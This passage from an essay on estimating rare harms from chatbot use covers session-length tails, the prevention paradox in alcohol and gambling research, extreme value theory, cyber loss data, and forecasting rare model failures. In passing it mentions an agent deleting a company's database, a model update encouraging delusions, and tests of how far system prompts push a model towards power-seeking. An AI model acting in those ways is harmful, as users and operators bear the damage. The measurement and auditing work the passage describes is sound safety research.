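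The 87% is less reliable than the 17% because it depends more on the assumed maximum session length. It would be 73% if the maximum were 500 turns instead of 2,000, and 94% if it were 10,000. With no maximum, the sum would be infinite. The 17%, which assumes constant risk per turn, only varies between 15% and 19% as the maximum changes from 500 to 10,000 turns. The *L*²/2 formula also assumes that harm is rare even in the longest sessions, since no session can have more than a 100% chance of harm. At the previous section's overall rate of roughly 170 harms per million sessions, accounting for this limit lowers the 87% to 84%.

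The previous section described decent evidence that some of a model's safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, but that evidence isn't enough to tell which of these curves is most accurate.

### Real session lengths

A median of about three turns is realistic for a general-purpose assistant. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a median of three exchanges for each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in a collection of shared conversations. The means were 7.5, 11.2 and 6.2. If every exchange carried the same risk, the Gemini conversations would include about 80% more harm per conversation than the Grok ones, with the same median. (People choose which conversations to share, so these may not be typical of the products.)

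A higher median doesn't imply a longer tail. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared real customer-service conversations with simulated ones. The simulated conversations had a median of six user turns, compared with three for the real ones. But the simulation stopped at eight turns, while about one in 20 real conversations reached ten or more.

Services built around characters or companionship seem to have heavier tails. *PIPPA* (2023) describes Character.AI logs in which the median conversation had 10 turns, the mean was about 40 and the longest had 11,491. On Chai, another chatbot platform, half of the conversations recorded on one day in October 2022 had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000, according to *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). The last two figures imply a tail index of about 1.1. If that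 pattern continued, conversations of 5,000 to 50,000 messages would contain almost as many messages in total as conversations of 500 to 5,000. Extremely long conversations would then account for a lot of the harm even if every message carried the same risk.

Analysts often remove the longest conversations from their data, which makes sense when they are studying typical use. The Chai researchers found that a few huge conversations could swing the mean, so they redefined it to cover only conversations of up to 100 messages. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) used a standard outlier rule and discarded 8,412 of 87,957 conversations, some of which ran past 700 turns.

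In the running example, the same rule would discard every session over about 9 turns, which is around 10% of sessions and close to the share in the real data. Those sessions produce 46% of the harm if the risk per turn is constant and 96% if it rises. Anyone who gets usage figures from a company or a published dataset should therefore ask whether someone has already trimmed them.

### Many people at small risk

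The best argument for looking at typical users comes from public health. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 to 44 were about 19 times as likely as mothers under 30 to have an affected baby. But the younger group had about 82 times as many births, so it accounted for 51% of cases and the older group for 11%.

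Rose's point is a special case of the sum above. The low-risk group produces more of the harm whenever the ratio of the groups' sizes is larger than the ratio of their risks. In the running example, the size ratio is 124. The risk ratio is 1 for flat risk, 26 for constant risk per turn, and 830 for rising risk, so the low-risk group produces more of the harm in the first two cases but not the third.

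As a consequence, a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it, which Rose called the "prevention paradox." Alcohol and gambling researchers tend to use the term for the narrower claim that most harm falls on low-risk people, the sense that matters here.

For alcohol, there is fairly good evidence that most of the harm occurs among people who are not the heaviest drinkers. *Alcohol Consumption and the Preventive Paradox* (Kreitman, 1986) found that people who drank more than the recommended "safe limits" were at high risk but made up a minority of alcohol casualties. One objection was that such findings relied on self-reported problems. *Alcohol and the preventive paradox* (Poikolainen, Paljarvi and Mäkelä, 2007) addressed this objection by linking Finnish surveys to hospital and death registers. The 90% of men who drank least accounted for 70% of alcohol-related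 hospital admissions and 64% of alcohol-related deaths.

These figures imply that the heaviest-drinking tenth of men had about four times as many admissions per head as the rest, and five times as many deaths. They would have accounted for most of the total only if their rate per head had been more than nine times that of the rest. The true gap may be wider, because the surveys were done between 1969 and 1984 and the registers ran to 2002. Many people's drinking must have changed after the surveys, which would make the groups look more alike than they were at the time of the harm.

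Limits on heavy use may still be worthwhile even if the paradox holds for alcohol. Kreitman also calculated that keeping everyone within the safe limits would bring the same gain as cutting everybody's drinking to about 70% of its current level. That is a large gain, and only the heavier drinkers would have to change.

### A heavy day in an ordinary month

The alcohol result also depends on how researchers measure drinking. In *Unravelling the preventive paradox for acute alcohol problems*, Stockwell, Hawks and colleagues (1996) reanalysed Kreitman's data together with an Australian survey. The paradox disappeared when they looked at how much people drank on the day of the harm, or on their heaviest day of the last four. Most of the acute harm came from bouts of heavy drinking by people whose average intake was low or moderate.

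The same thing could easily happen with chatbots. Someone who has 29 sessions of 3 turns in a month and one of 300 turns has a median session of 3 turns. If the long session goes badly, the harm will be attributed to an ordinary user when people are sorted by their typical use, but to a long session when sessions are sorted by length. As with counting harms, the session is the better unit for a cap on session length, and a person's total use is better for harm that builds up over weeks or months.

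A claim that ordinary users suffer most of the harm needs checking before anyone uses it to argue against a limit. It may be true even if most of the harm in the same data occurs in heavy sessions.

### The dispute over gambling

Gambling researchers have argued about the prevention paradox for years, and their data make the arithmetic easy to follow. In *Gambling Harm and the Prevention Paradox in Massachusetts*, Volberg, Zorn and colleagues (2021) sorted 5,481 regular gamblers by their answers to seven questions about loss of control and dependence, and counted the harms each group reported.

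| Signs of lost control or dependence | People | Average harms per person | Total harms | Share of harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,476 | 0.04 | 195 | 16% |
| 1–2 | 829 | 0.51 | 426 | 36% |
| 3–4 | 115 | 2.14 | 246 | 21% |
| 5 or more | 61 | 5.31 | 324 | 27% |

People in the top group averaged 33 times as many harms as people outside it, but were outnumbered 89 to one. As a result, 73% of harms occurred outside the top group, and Volberg and colleagues concluded that the paradox held.

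The conclusion depends a good deal on the cutoff for the highest-risk group, which was taken from an earlier Finnish study so that the two studies would be comparable. That is reasonable, but with the cutoff one step lower, the top two groups, about 3% of the gamblers, account for 48% of the harms. Most harm therefore fell outside the highest-risk group, but it was still very concentrated. The shares are also rough, since part of the sample came from an online panel whose members reported specific harms three to four times as often as people in the random sample.

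Browne and Rockloff (2018), in *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox*, surveyed 1,524 people in the Australian state of Victoria about 72 harms and reached a similar conclusion. Lower-risk gamblers, as a group, accounted for more cases of most harms than problem gamblers did, including serious harms such as job loss and domestic violence. Some severe and rare harms were exceptions.

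Critics think surveys like these count too many things as harm. Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, objected to low severity thresholds and to yes-or-no scoring, which gives the same score to a person who had a problem once and a person who has it constantly. Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2020), in *Opportunity Cost and Gambling*, examined the ten harms that low-risk gamblers reported most often. They classed six as ordinary substitution, such as having less to save or spending less on other recreation, which can happen with any expensive hobby.

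The way harm is scored seems to affect how much of it is attributed to low-risk users. In *Measuring Gambling Harm* (2021), a survey of 554 gamblers, low-risk gamblers had a large share of the harm when harms were scored yes or no, but this mostly disappeared when people could say how serious a harm was or how far gambling had caused it.

*The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) contains a decent reply to critics who faulted a ten-item screen for gambling harm for relying on mild items. In the studies it reviewed, gamblers who scored zero had the same wellbeing as people who didn't gamble, while those who scored one or more were measurably worse off, and more so the higher they scored. That suggests the mild items detect real harm, though people who are already unhappy may also be more likely to report harm. One of the studies found that yes-or-no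 and graded versions of the screen performed about equally well.

This evidence is also a weak guide to usage limits because Volberg and colleagues sorted people by loss of control, not by how much they gambled. Their table therefore can't show whether heavy use produces most of the harm. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, addresses that question more directly. It concludes that measures aimed at the whole population may work particularly well where harm rises in a straight line with consumption, or rises quickly at first and then levels off. The second pattern would support the typical-user view more than constant risk per turn would, but less than flat risk would. If a session's risk grew with the square root of its length, sessions over 50 turns would produce 4% of the harm in the running example.

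### Mild and severe harms

Within the same population, the paradox can hold for mild harms but not for severe ones. In Massachusetts, the group with the most signs of lost control made up less than a third of the gamblers who reported one, two or three harms, but at least 90% of those who reported nine or more. Volberg and colleagues report that in the Finnish study, the corresponding group accounted for over half of the health, relationship and illegal-activity harms, even though people outside it accounted for most harms overall. In Massachusetts, the group accounted for less than half of the harms in every category, so the pattern in one place may not hold in another.

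The systematic review *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?* found that lower-risk groups had most of the harms by number, while the most severe harms usually appeared among problem gamblers. It suggests scoring harms by severity as well as counting them. Counting people instead of harms hides differences in severity even more. In *National burden of gambling in Japan*, no-risk and low-risk gamblers made up over 60% of those harmed, but that figure counts a person with less spending money the same as a person in serious trouble.

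The calculation can account for severity by multiplying each term of the sum by the average severity of harms at that session length. Suppose the running example has 1,000 mild harms, spread evenly over sessions, and 50 severe harms that follow the rising-risk curve. If every harm counts equally, sessions over 50 turns produce 5% of the harm. If one severe harm counts as much as 100 mild ones, those sessions produce 73%. People will disagree about the weight of 100 because it is a moral judgement, but counting every harm equally is also a moral judgement, and a very strange one for outcomes like suicide.

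It is better to work out how much comes from heavy and ordinary use separately for each kind of harm before combining the results. A company that adds up off-tone replies, bad advice and psychotic episodes will probably find that ordinary sessions produce nearly all the harm it counted, because mild problems will far outnumber severe ones.

### When ordinary use does produce most of the harm

If the paradox holds for some harm on a chat service, typical-user data are valuable because they describe the sessions where most of the harm happens. But they don't help much in choosing a cap on session length. For example, if the risk is flat, over 99% of the harm occurs in sessions of 50 turns or fewer, and half of it in sessions of about 3 turns or fewer. A cap low enough to affect those sessions would make the service nearly useless.

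The equivalent of Rose's population-wide measures would be a change that makes every session a little safer, such as training the model better. If the risk per turn is constant, getting everyone to talk somewhat less would also work, since 30% fewer turns would mean 30% less harm. The public-health argument is strongest when the risk per turn is constant, but that is also when a length limit is least useful, so a company that relies on the argument should put its effort into the model.

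### Other merits of the median

The median can also be estimated more precisely than the mean in the running example. With a random sample of 10,000 sessions, the sample median would usually be within about 0.04 turns of the true median, while the sample mean could easily be off by 0.4. The median is the better measure of whether a redesign has changed ordinary use.

The median is also hard to distort, which is an advantage if a regulator wants a figure that a few accounts can't manipulate. If a single account added 1,000 automated sessions of 2,000 turns to a million real ones, the mean would rise from 5.8 turns to 7.8, while the median would move by about 0.002.

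But the median would change just as little if those 1,000 sessions came from people in serious trouble. If risk is rising and harm is rare enough for the *L*²/2 formula to hold, those sessions would multiply the expected harm nearly twelvefold. So the median's resistance to outliers is an advantage only if the outliers are noise or carry no more than their share of the risk.

The median also helps estimate the burden a cap would place on ordinary users. A median of 3.2 turns rules out a 3-turn cap, which would interrupt more than half of all sessions. Comparing the burden of a 30-turn cap with that of a 300-turn cap requires the upper percentiles. These are also usage data and are much easier to obtain than a risk curve, so there is a good case for measuring burden this way.

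The median would be a good guide to the tail if light and heavy use always moved together. If every session in the running example doubled in length, the median would double too, and harm would double with constant risk per turn or quadruple with rising risk. There is some evidence of this pattern in gambling. According to the review of gambling consumption, young people with low, intermediate and high levels of gambling all gambled less often after Norway banned banknote slots on gaming machines in 2006. But that ban affected everyone, and usage can also change for reasons that affect mainly the heaviest users. For example, Claude Code's longest turns grew much longer while the median held steady.

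## Estimating extreme use and extreme losses from limited data

A dataset may contain very few of the sessions that matter most for harm. A company with complete logs of a million sessions can count how many ran past 500 turns. But small services, outside auditors who have only a sample, and anyone studying the harms themselves (of which there may be only a few dozen) have to estimate the tail from a handful of extreme cases. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that provides methods for doing this.

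### Why maxima behave differently from averages

In an average of a thousand sessions, each session has a weight of one thousandth, so unusually long and short ones mostly cancel out. This is why the central limit theorem works, and the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the values, as long as their variance is finite. The maximum is the length of a single session, so no other session offsets it, and its size depends on how quickly the tail of the distribution thins.

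On the thin-tailed service from the first section, the longest of a million sessions would be about 60 turns, and each doubling of the number of sessions would add only about 3 turns. On the heavy-tailed service, with no maximum length, the longest of a million sessions would be about 20,000 turns, and each doubling would multiply that by about 1.6, so a second million sessions would raise it to about 32,000.

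After suitable rescaling, the maximum of many independent values can converge to only three kinds of distribution. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) matches these to heavy tails, light tails, and tails that stop at a finite endpoint.

### The generalized Pareto distribution

Using only the maximum wastes data, so analysts usually pick a high threshold *u* and study every value above it. For nearly all the distributions that people use in practice, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The probability that a value already above *u* exceeds it by more than *y* is

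(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* sets the typical size of the excess. The shape *ξ* determines how the tail thins:

- If *ξ* is positive, the tail is heavy, with a tail index α of 1/*ξ*.
- If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*), the steady decay of the thin-tailed service.
- If *ξ* is negative, there is a maximum, at *u* + *σ*/|*ξ*|.

This formula keeps its form when the threshold rises. If values above 50 follow it, those above 100 do too, with the same *ξ* and a new *σ*. A law for "everything above a high threshold" needs this property, since nobody can say exactly where "high" begins. As Chen and Wang (2024) explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, generalized Pareto distributions are the only possible nontrivial limits for such excesses.

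In the running example with no ceiling, sessions above 50 turns have *ξ* = 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 and *σ* = 50/1.5 ≈ 33 turns. The formula then simplifies to (1 + *y*/50)^(−1.5), which is the original Pareto curve starting from 50.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an auditor has a random sample of 12,500 sessions from the running example, of which 100 pass 50 turns. To fit a curve to the tail, the auditor must choose a threshold where the tail begins, low enough to leave sufficient data but high enough to keep ordinary sessions from distorting the fit. In tests on artificial data, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, found that setting the threshold too low caused larger errors than setting it slightly too high. They recommend the threshold at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data, a method that worked well when the tail held about 1,000 values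 or more.

A mean-excess plot helps check whether a generalized Pareto distribution fits the tail. For each threshold, it shows the average amount by which values above the threshold exceed it. If the distribution fits and its mean is finite, the plot should be a straight line, flat for a thin tail and sloping upward for a heavy one.

| Threshold | Thin-tailed service | Heavy tail, no ceiling | Heavy tail, 2,000-turn ceiling |
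|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 4 | 20 | 18 |
| 100 turns | 4 | 200 | 136 |
| 500 turns | 4 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 1,000 turns | 4 | 2,000 | 359 |
| 1,500 turns | 4 | 3,000 | 220 |

The values in the last column turn downward near the ceiling, but the auditor's sample would contain only about three sessions of more than 500 turns, too few to show this. The plot also fails if the true mean is infinite, as Chen and Wang point out, because the averages it relies on never converge.

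### Fitting the tail

The Hill estimator is the simplest way to estimate the tail index, α. It divides each of the *k* values above the threshold by the threshold and takes the natural logarithm of each result. The estimate of α is 1 divided by the average of these logarithms. With a threshold of 50 turns, a 100-turn session contributes ln 2, or 0.69, and a 500-turn session contributes ln 10, or 2.3. If the average over the auditor's 100 sessions is 0.67, the estimate is about 1.5.

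The standard error is about α/√*k*, here 0.15, so the 95% interval for α runs from about 1.2 to 1.8. To estimate the length that a share *q* of all sessions exceeds, the auditor also needs the share *s* that passes the threshold *u*, here 0.8%. That length is *u* × (*s*/*q*)^(1/α). For the 99.99th percentile, it is 50 × 80^(1/1.5), or about 930 turns.

| Length exceeded by one session in | With α = 1.8 | With α = 1.5 | With α = 1.2 | True value with the 2,000-turn ceiling |
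|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 160 | 200 | 280 | 196 |
| 10,000 | 570 | 930 | 1,900 | 770 |
| 1 million | 7,500 | 20,000 | 86,000 | 1,960 |
| 10 million | 27,000 | 93,000 | 580,000 | 1,996 |

(The calculations use the unrounded ends of the interval.)

These lengths are return levels, which are exceeded once on average in a given period or number of cases. The hundred-year flood is the best-known example. On a service with a million sessions a month, one session a month should exceed the length in the third row.

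The first two rows are useful, but the last two are absurd for this service, which ends every session at 2,000 turns. Even without that limit, a 93,000-turn session at one turn a minute would last over two months with no break for sleep. The longest session in the auditor's sample would probably be around 1,000 turns, so this estimate is for a session about 90 times longer than any used to fit the model. The auditor could not have known from the 100 data points alone that these estimates were absurd.

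The Hill estimator assumes a Pareto tail, so its interval is also too narrow if the auditor isn't sure that the tail is heavy. Fitting the full generalized Pareto distribution, with both *ξ* and *σ* unknown, gives *ξ* a standard error of about (1 + *ξ*)/√*k*. With 100 sessions, the interval for α then runs from about 1.0 to 2.9.

### Testing for a power law

A power law is a tail that thins in proportion to a fixed power of size, as the Pareto distribution does. People often claim to have found one because their data look straight on a graph with logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong. They generated 10,000 whole-number values with a true tail index of 1.5, then fitted a line to an ordinary histogram. The line implied an index of about 0.5, which would have turned a finite mean into an infinite one. (They write the exponent as the tail index plus 1, so their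 2.5 is an index of 1.5.)

Their own test begins by fitting a power law by maximum likelihood, as the Hill estimator does. Next, they simulate many datasets from the fitted power law and measure how much each one differs from its own best fit. If at least a tenth of the simulated datasets differ from their fits more than the real one does, the power law is plausible. Finally, they check whether another distribution, such as the log-normal (a bell curve in the logarithm of the values), makes the data more probable.

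Of 24 datasets that people had thought might follow power laws, 17 passed the simulation test. But for most of those 17, another distribution was also plausible, and only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* gave a truly convincing power law. In samples of 100 values or fewer, the simulation test couldn't rule out a power law even when the data came from a log-normal or exponential distribution.

The choice between a log-normal and a Pareto curve matters little within the range of the data but a great deal beyond it. A log-normal can match the running example's Pareto curve on the share of sessions over 50 turns and the share over 300. Between those lengths, the two curves differ by at most about 10%. One session in 10,000 exceeds 770 turns under the log-normal and 930 under the Pareto. One in 10 million exceeds 17,000 turns under the log-normal and 93,000 under the Pareto.

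Extrapolation can also fail because the sample lacks a rare kind of case. For example, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that forecasts of toxic output were too low for all eleven language models tested.

### From long sessions to large losses

The largest losses don't necessarily come from the heaviest use. An agent can delete a company's database in the second minute of a session, so even perfect usage logs may not be enough to estimate how bad the worst losses could be.

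If losses do grow with session length, in proportion to *L*^*k*, a usage tail index of α gives a loss tail index of α/*k*. For example, if the loss grows with the square of length, a usage tail index of 1.5 gives a loss tail index of 0.75. A loss tail index below 1 means that *k* is greater than α, which is the previous section's condition for the longest sessions to produce most of the harm. It also means that, without a ceiling, the average loss is infinite.

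Cyber incidents are a helpful comparison because researchers and insurers have recorded them for years. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost per incident. Studies of financial losses have also found indices below 1. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, analysed a commercial database in which malicious data breaches had a median loss of $530,000 and a mean of $25 million. Their Hill estimates of the tail index were mostly below 0.5, and they concluded that cyber losses generally have infinite means.

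This strong conclusion calls for caution. Only 3,792 of the database's 132,126 events had both a recorded loss and the company details needed for the analysis, and companies may be more likely to disclose some losses than others. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), a theoretical paper that reviews this evidence, reports that infinite-mean models fit several such datasets better than finite-mean ones, but that we can never be sure a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model. Some risk analysts still prefer the log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses it for losses per incident but notes that it understates the extreme tail.

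The newest estimate uses insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) identified over 150 incidents that each hit several organisations and used the number of victims, adjusted for the year, as a proxy for economic loss. A power law with a tail index of 0.74 was a plausible fit. A log-normal and a power law with a cutoff fitted slightly better, but the differences were too small to show which distribution is right.

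Henderson and colleagues then extrapolated to an incident 100 times the size of the largest in their data. They expect one every 206 years on average, which they find fairly reassuring for insurers. But the estimate's standard deviation across resampled versions of the data is 621 years. Five years of claims provide little information about an event that rare, and using the log-normal would produce a different estimate.

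### What an infinite mean implies

When the tail index is 1 or less, the sample average does not converge. It tends to grow as more data come in, because eventually one loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined. With an index of 0.7, ten times as many incidents would produce roughly 27 times the total loss, so the average loss per incident would be about 2.7 times as large. A company that estimated its average loss from a quiet year would usually underestimate it badly.

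Pooling risks also stops helping. An insurer normally prefers a tenth of each of ten independent risks to the whole of one, but Chen and Wang describe a proof that for Pareto losses with infinite mean, the tenths are more likely to exceed any given total. When the mean is infinite, measures that average over the tail, such as expected shortfall, are infinite too. Percentiles stay finite, so the loss that one case in a thousand exceeds is still a meaningful measure.

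Real losses are always finite, because there is only so much money in the world and only so many people. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the observed losses better, and that imposing a bound can give varying or misleading results. For example, suppose losses start at $1,000 and have a tail index of 0.7. The average loss is about $16,000 with a ceiling of $1 million and about $145,000 with a ceiling of $1 billion, so it depends mostly on the choice of ceiling. In contrast, the 2,000-turn ceiling barely changes the mean session length in the running example, where the index is 1.5.

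Estimating the maximum loss from past data is risky. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. It found strong statistical evidence of a maximum breach size of about 200 million records, which it expected to grow by half within five years. A follow-up, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019), used a dataset whose largest breach was 3 billion records, 15 times the estimated maximum. That breach made up about a fifth of all the records lost.

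It is much safer to take a ceiling from how a system works than to estimate one from limited data. If the server ends every session at 2,000 turns, the maximum length doesn't need to be estimated. An agent that can spend at most $500 can't lose more than that through its own purchases, though it can do other kinds of damage. One advantage of a usage limit is that it replaces an uncertain tail of session lengths with a known maximum, but it doesn't cap the harm done before that point.

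### Repeat users and shared causes

The standard errors above assume that sessions are independent, but the auditor's 100 long sessions might come from only 20 people. If each person's sessions are similar in length, the sample carries about as much information as 20 independent sessions. The interval for α then widens to 0.8 to 2.2, and the 99.99th percentile could be from about 380 to 9,000 turns. The wider interval includes values of α of 1 or less, for which the mean is infinite.

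To allow for this, the auditor can resample people instead of sessions. This means drawing users at random with replacement, keeping all of each drawn user's sessions, refitting the tail, and repeating the process a thousand times. The spread of the results gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty. The auditor can also keep only each person's longest session in a week. This suits the question of how extreme a person's use gets, but the percentile then describes weekly longest sessions instead of all sessions.

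Losses can also share a cause. If a model update makes a chatbot encourage delusions, thousands of conversations may go wrong in the same week, and treating them as independent events would make the estimates look far too precise. Henderson and colleagues avoid this by counting an attack with many victims as one event. An AI company could likewise count all the harms from one faulty update as a single event.

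### Tails that change over time

A fitted tail describes the period the data came from. Wheatley and colleagues (2019) found that the tail index for hacking breaches had fallen from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015, so very large breaches had become relatively more common. The index for other kinds of breach changed little. The researchers acknowledge that another group disagrees that breaches in general have become heavier-tailed.

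Such a change would be hard to see in ordinary usage figures. If the running example's tail index fell from 1.5 to 1.3, the median session would rise only from 3.2 turns to 3.4, although without the ceiling the 99.99th percentile would rise from 930 turns to about 2,400. With 100 long sessions before the change and 100 after it, the fall of 0.2 in the index would be about one standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 in each period, it would be about three standard errors.

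Wheatley and colleagues tracked the change by refitting the tail to a moving window of 50 breaches. Malavasi and colleagues let the parameters of the generalized Pareto distribution vary with time and with features of the company, such as its size and industry. Either approach would work for usage data. A shorter window reveals changes sooner but gives noisier estimates, so a small service may have to choose between a precise estimate of last year's tail and an imprecise one of this month's.

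### Are tail estimates too uncertain to use?

Everyone can agree on a median, but tail estimates are so uncertain that one could reasonably conclude they are no basis for policy. The 99.99th percentile might be 570 turns or 1,900, experts disagree about whether cyber losses have a finite mean, and a respected method gave a maximum that was wrong by a factor of 15.

But someone who sets a limit from the median is also assuming something about the tail, without writing it down. It is better to calculate an upper bound that accounts for the uncertainty and base the limit on that. If the Pareto model is right and the sessions are independent, the auditor can be 95% confident from the 100 sessions that the 99.99th percentile is below about 1,650 turns. With 1,000 long sessions and the same estimate of α, the bound would fall to about 1,090. A regulator that judged companies by the upper bound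 would therefore give them a reason to collect and share more data.

The bound can also guide staffing. Suppose a company wants a person to review every session that passes 300 turns. The best estimate is 5 such sessions in 10,000, with a range from 3 to 9. The company can hire enough reviewers to handle 9 in 10,000 and accept that some may have little to do.

This works only for modest extrapolation. At one session in 10 million, the upper end of the range was 580,000 turns, which is high enough to justify almost any restriction. The confidence bound also accounts only for sampling error. The tail may have a different shape, so the auditor should also fit a log-normal and report the higher of the two bounds. For losses, if the interval for the tail index includes values of 1 or less, the data provide no finite upper bound on the mean. The company then has to use a percentile instead, or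 build in a ceiling that holds whatever the tail index is, such as a spending cap for an agent.

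## Forecasting rare model failures at the scale of deployment

Before releasing a model, a company has no usage logs and has to rely on tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query should happen about ten times in ten million queries and 1,000 times in a billion, but a test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

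### Rare prompts, rare replies and rare sessions

A failure can be rare because few people send the kind of prompt that causes it. It can also be a rare reply to an ordinary prompt, since models choose their words partly at random. Or it may happen only late in very long sessions, which few users have.

The right test depends on whether every prompt carries the same small risk or a few prompts carry all of it. Suppose a company can test a million replies and the failure rate is one in a million. If the risk is the same for every prompt, sampling 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. If one prompt in a million always fails and the rest never do, the same test has a 0.1% chance, because it tries only 1,000 prompts. Sending a million different prompts once each would give a 63% chance in both cases.

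Neither design provides much evidence about long sessions. Even a random sample of whole sessions includes few of them, and a test made up of single prompts contains none.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts

Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability, the probability that a given prompt produces a given unwanted behaviour when the model is sampled once. A prompt that produces the behaviour once in a thousand tries will probably pass a test that samples one reply. But measuring the elicitation probability provides useful information even when no failure occurs.

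The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). This spreads out very small probabilities, and a higher score still means a higher risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, and convert the scores back to probabilities.

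Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in 100 million, and the riskiest prompt has a probability of one in a million. In the table for this invented example, the first two rows come from the test and the others are forecasts.

| Riskiest prompt in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
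| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | −0.90 | 1 in 12 |

The score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in prompts. Extreme value theory allows other tail shapes, and Jones and colleagues chose this one partly by analogy with how models improve during training. The main argument for it is that the forecasts were fairly accurate.

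The line can be used to predict three kinds of risk. One is the worst-query risk shown in the table, which is the highest elicitation probability among all queries in a deployment. Another is the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, the model fails at least 1% of the time on about one prompt in 6.6 million.

The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. For elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, it is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), the same formula that gives a session's risk from the risk at each turn. The aggregate risk can be high when the other two risks are low. If ten million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the worst-query risk is one in a million, but the aggregate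 risk is 99.995%.

In the example, the average risk is about 30 failures per billion queries. Around four fifths of that risk comes from prompts rarer than one in 10,000, and a test of 1,000 prompts would probably include none of them.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of harmful answers in general.

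The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal distribution to −log *p*, using the mean and standard deviation of all the test prompts. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecasts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

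Both forecasts used the same test prompts, so they offer a reasonable comparison of typical and extreme data. The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary prompts, while the line is fitted only to the ten most extreme. When the number of test prompts rose from 100 to 1,000, the line's average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3, but the log-normal's barely changed. The gap was wider for behaviour frequency, where the average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude for the line and 3.7 for the log-normal.

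In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full replies and checked them for useful harmful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked without hostile prompts. In multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power, it predicted how far the worst of many thousands of ordinary system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would push the model towards the bad option. Its average error was 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal.

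These results are encouraging, but they come from models that are now old, the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. The largest deployments in the worst-query tests had 90,000 queries, so forecasting for a billion queries means extending the line much further than anyone has checked. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that users don't change their prompts in response to the model.

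Jones and colleagues also suggest using the method for monitoring. A company could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and forecast how much longer a deployment could continue at low risk. This forecast would suit a temporary limit during a trial release, such as a cap on total queries until the company reviews the results.

### When the test lacks a kind of prompt

The line can be badly wrong if the test leaves out the kinds of prompts that are riskiest in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts for toxic prompts were too low for all eleven models. They split the error into three parts: random noise, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of input missing from the test. Leaving out a kind of input always lowers the forecast. Random noise tends to raise it when the line uses ten scores, which may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk in only a third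 of cases.

In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A test of 96 layouts would usually include none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 would include about three. If the agent's performance on the rare layouts is unrelated to its performance on the common ones, no method that uses only the common layouts can predict how it will do on the rare ones.

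Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and trained the model to reduce the difference between the forecast and the outcome. This cut the squared forecast error 14-fold for the grid agent and about 60-fold for a language model told to keep a password secret, which means the errors themselves became roughly four and eight times smaller.

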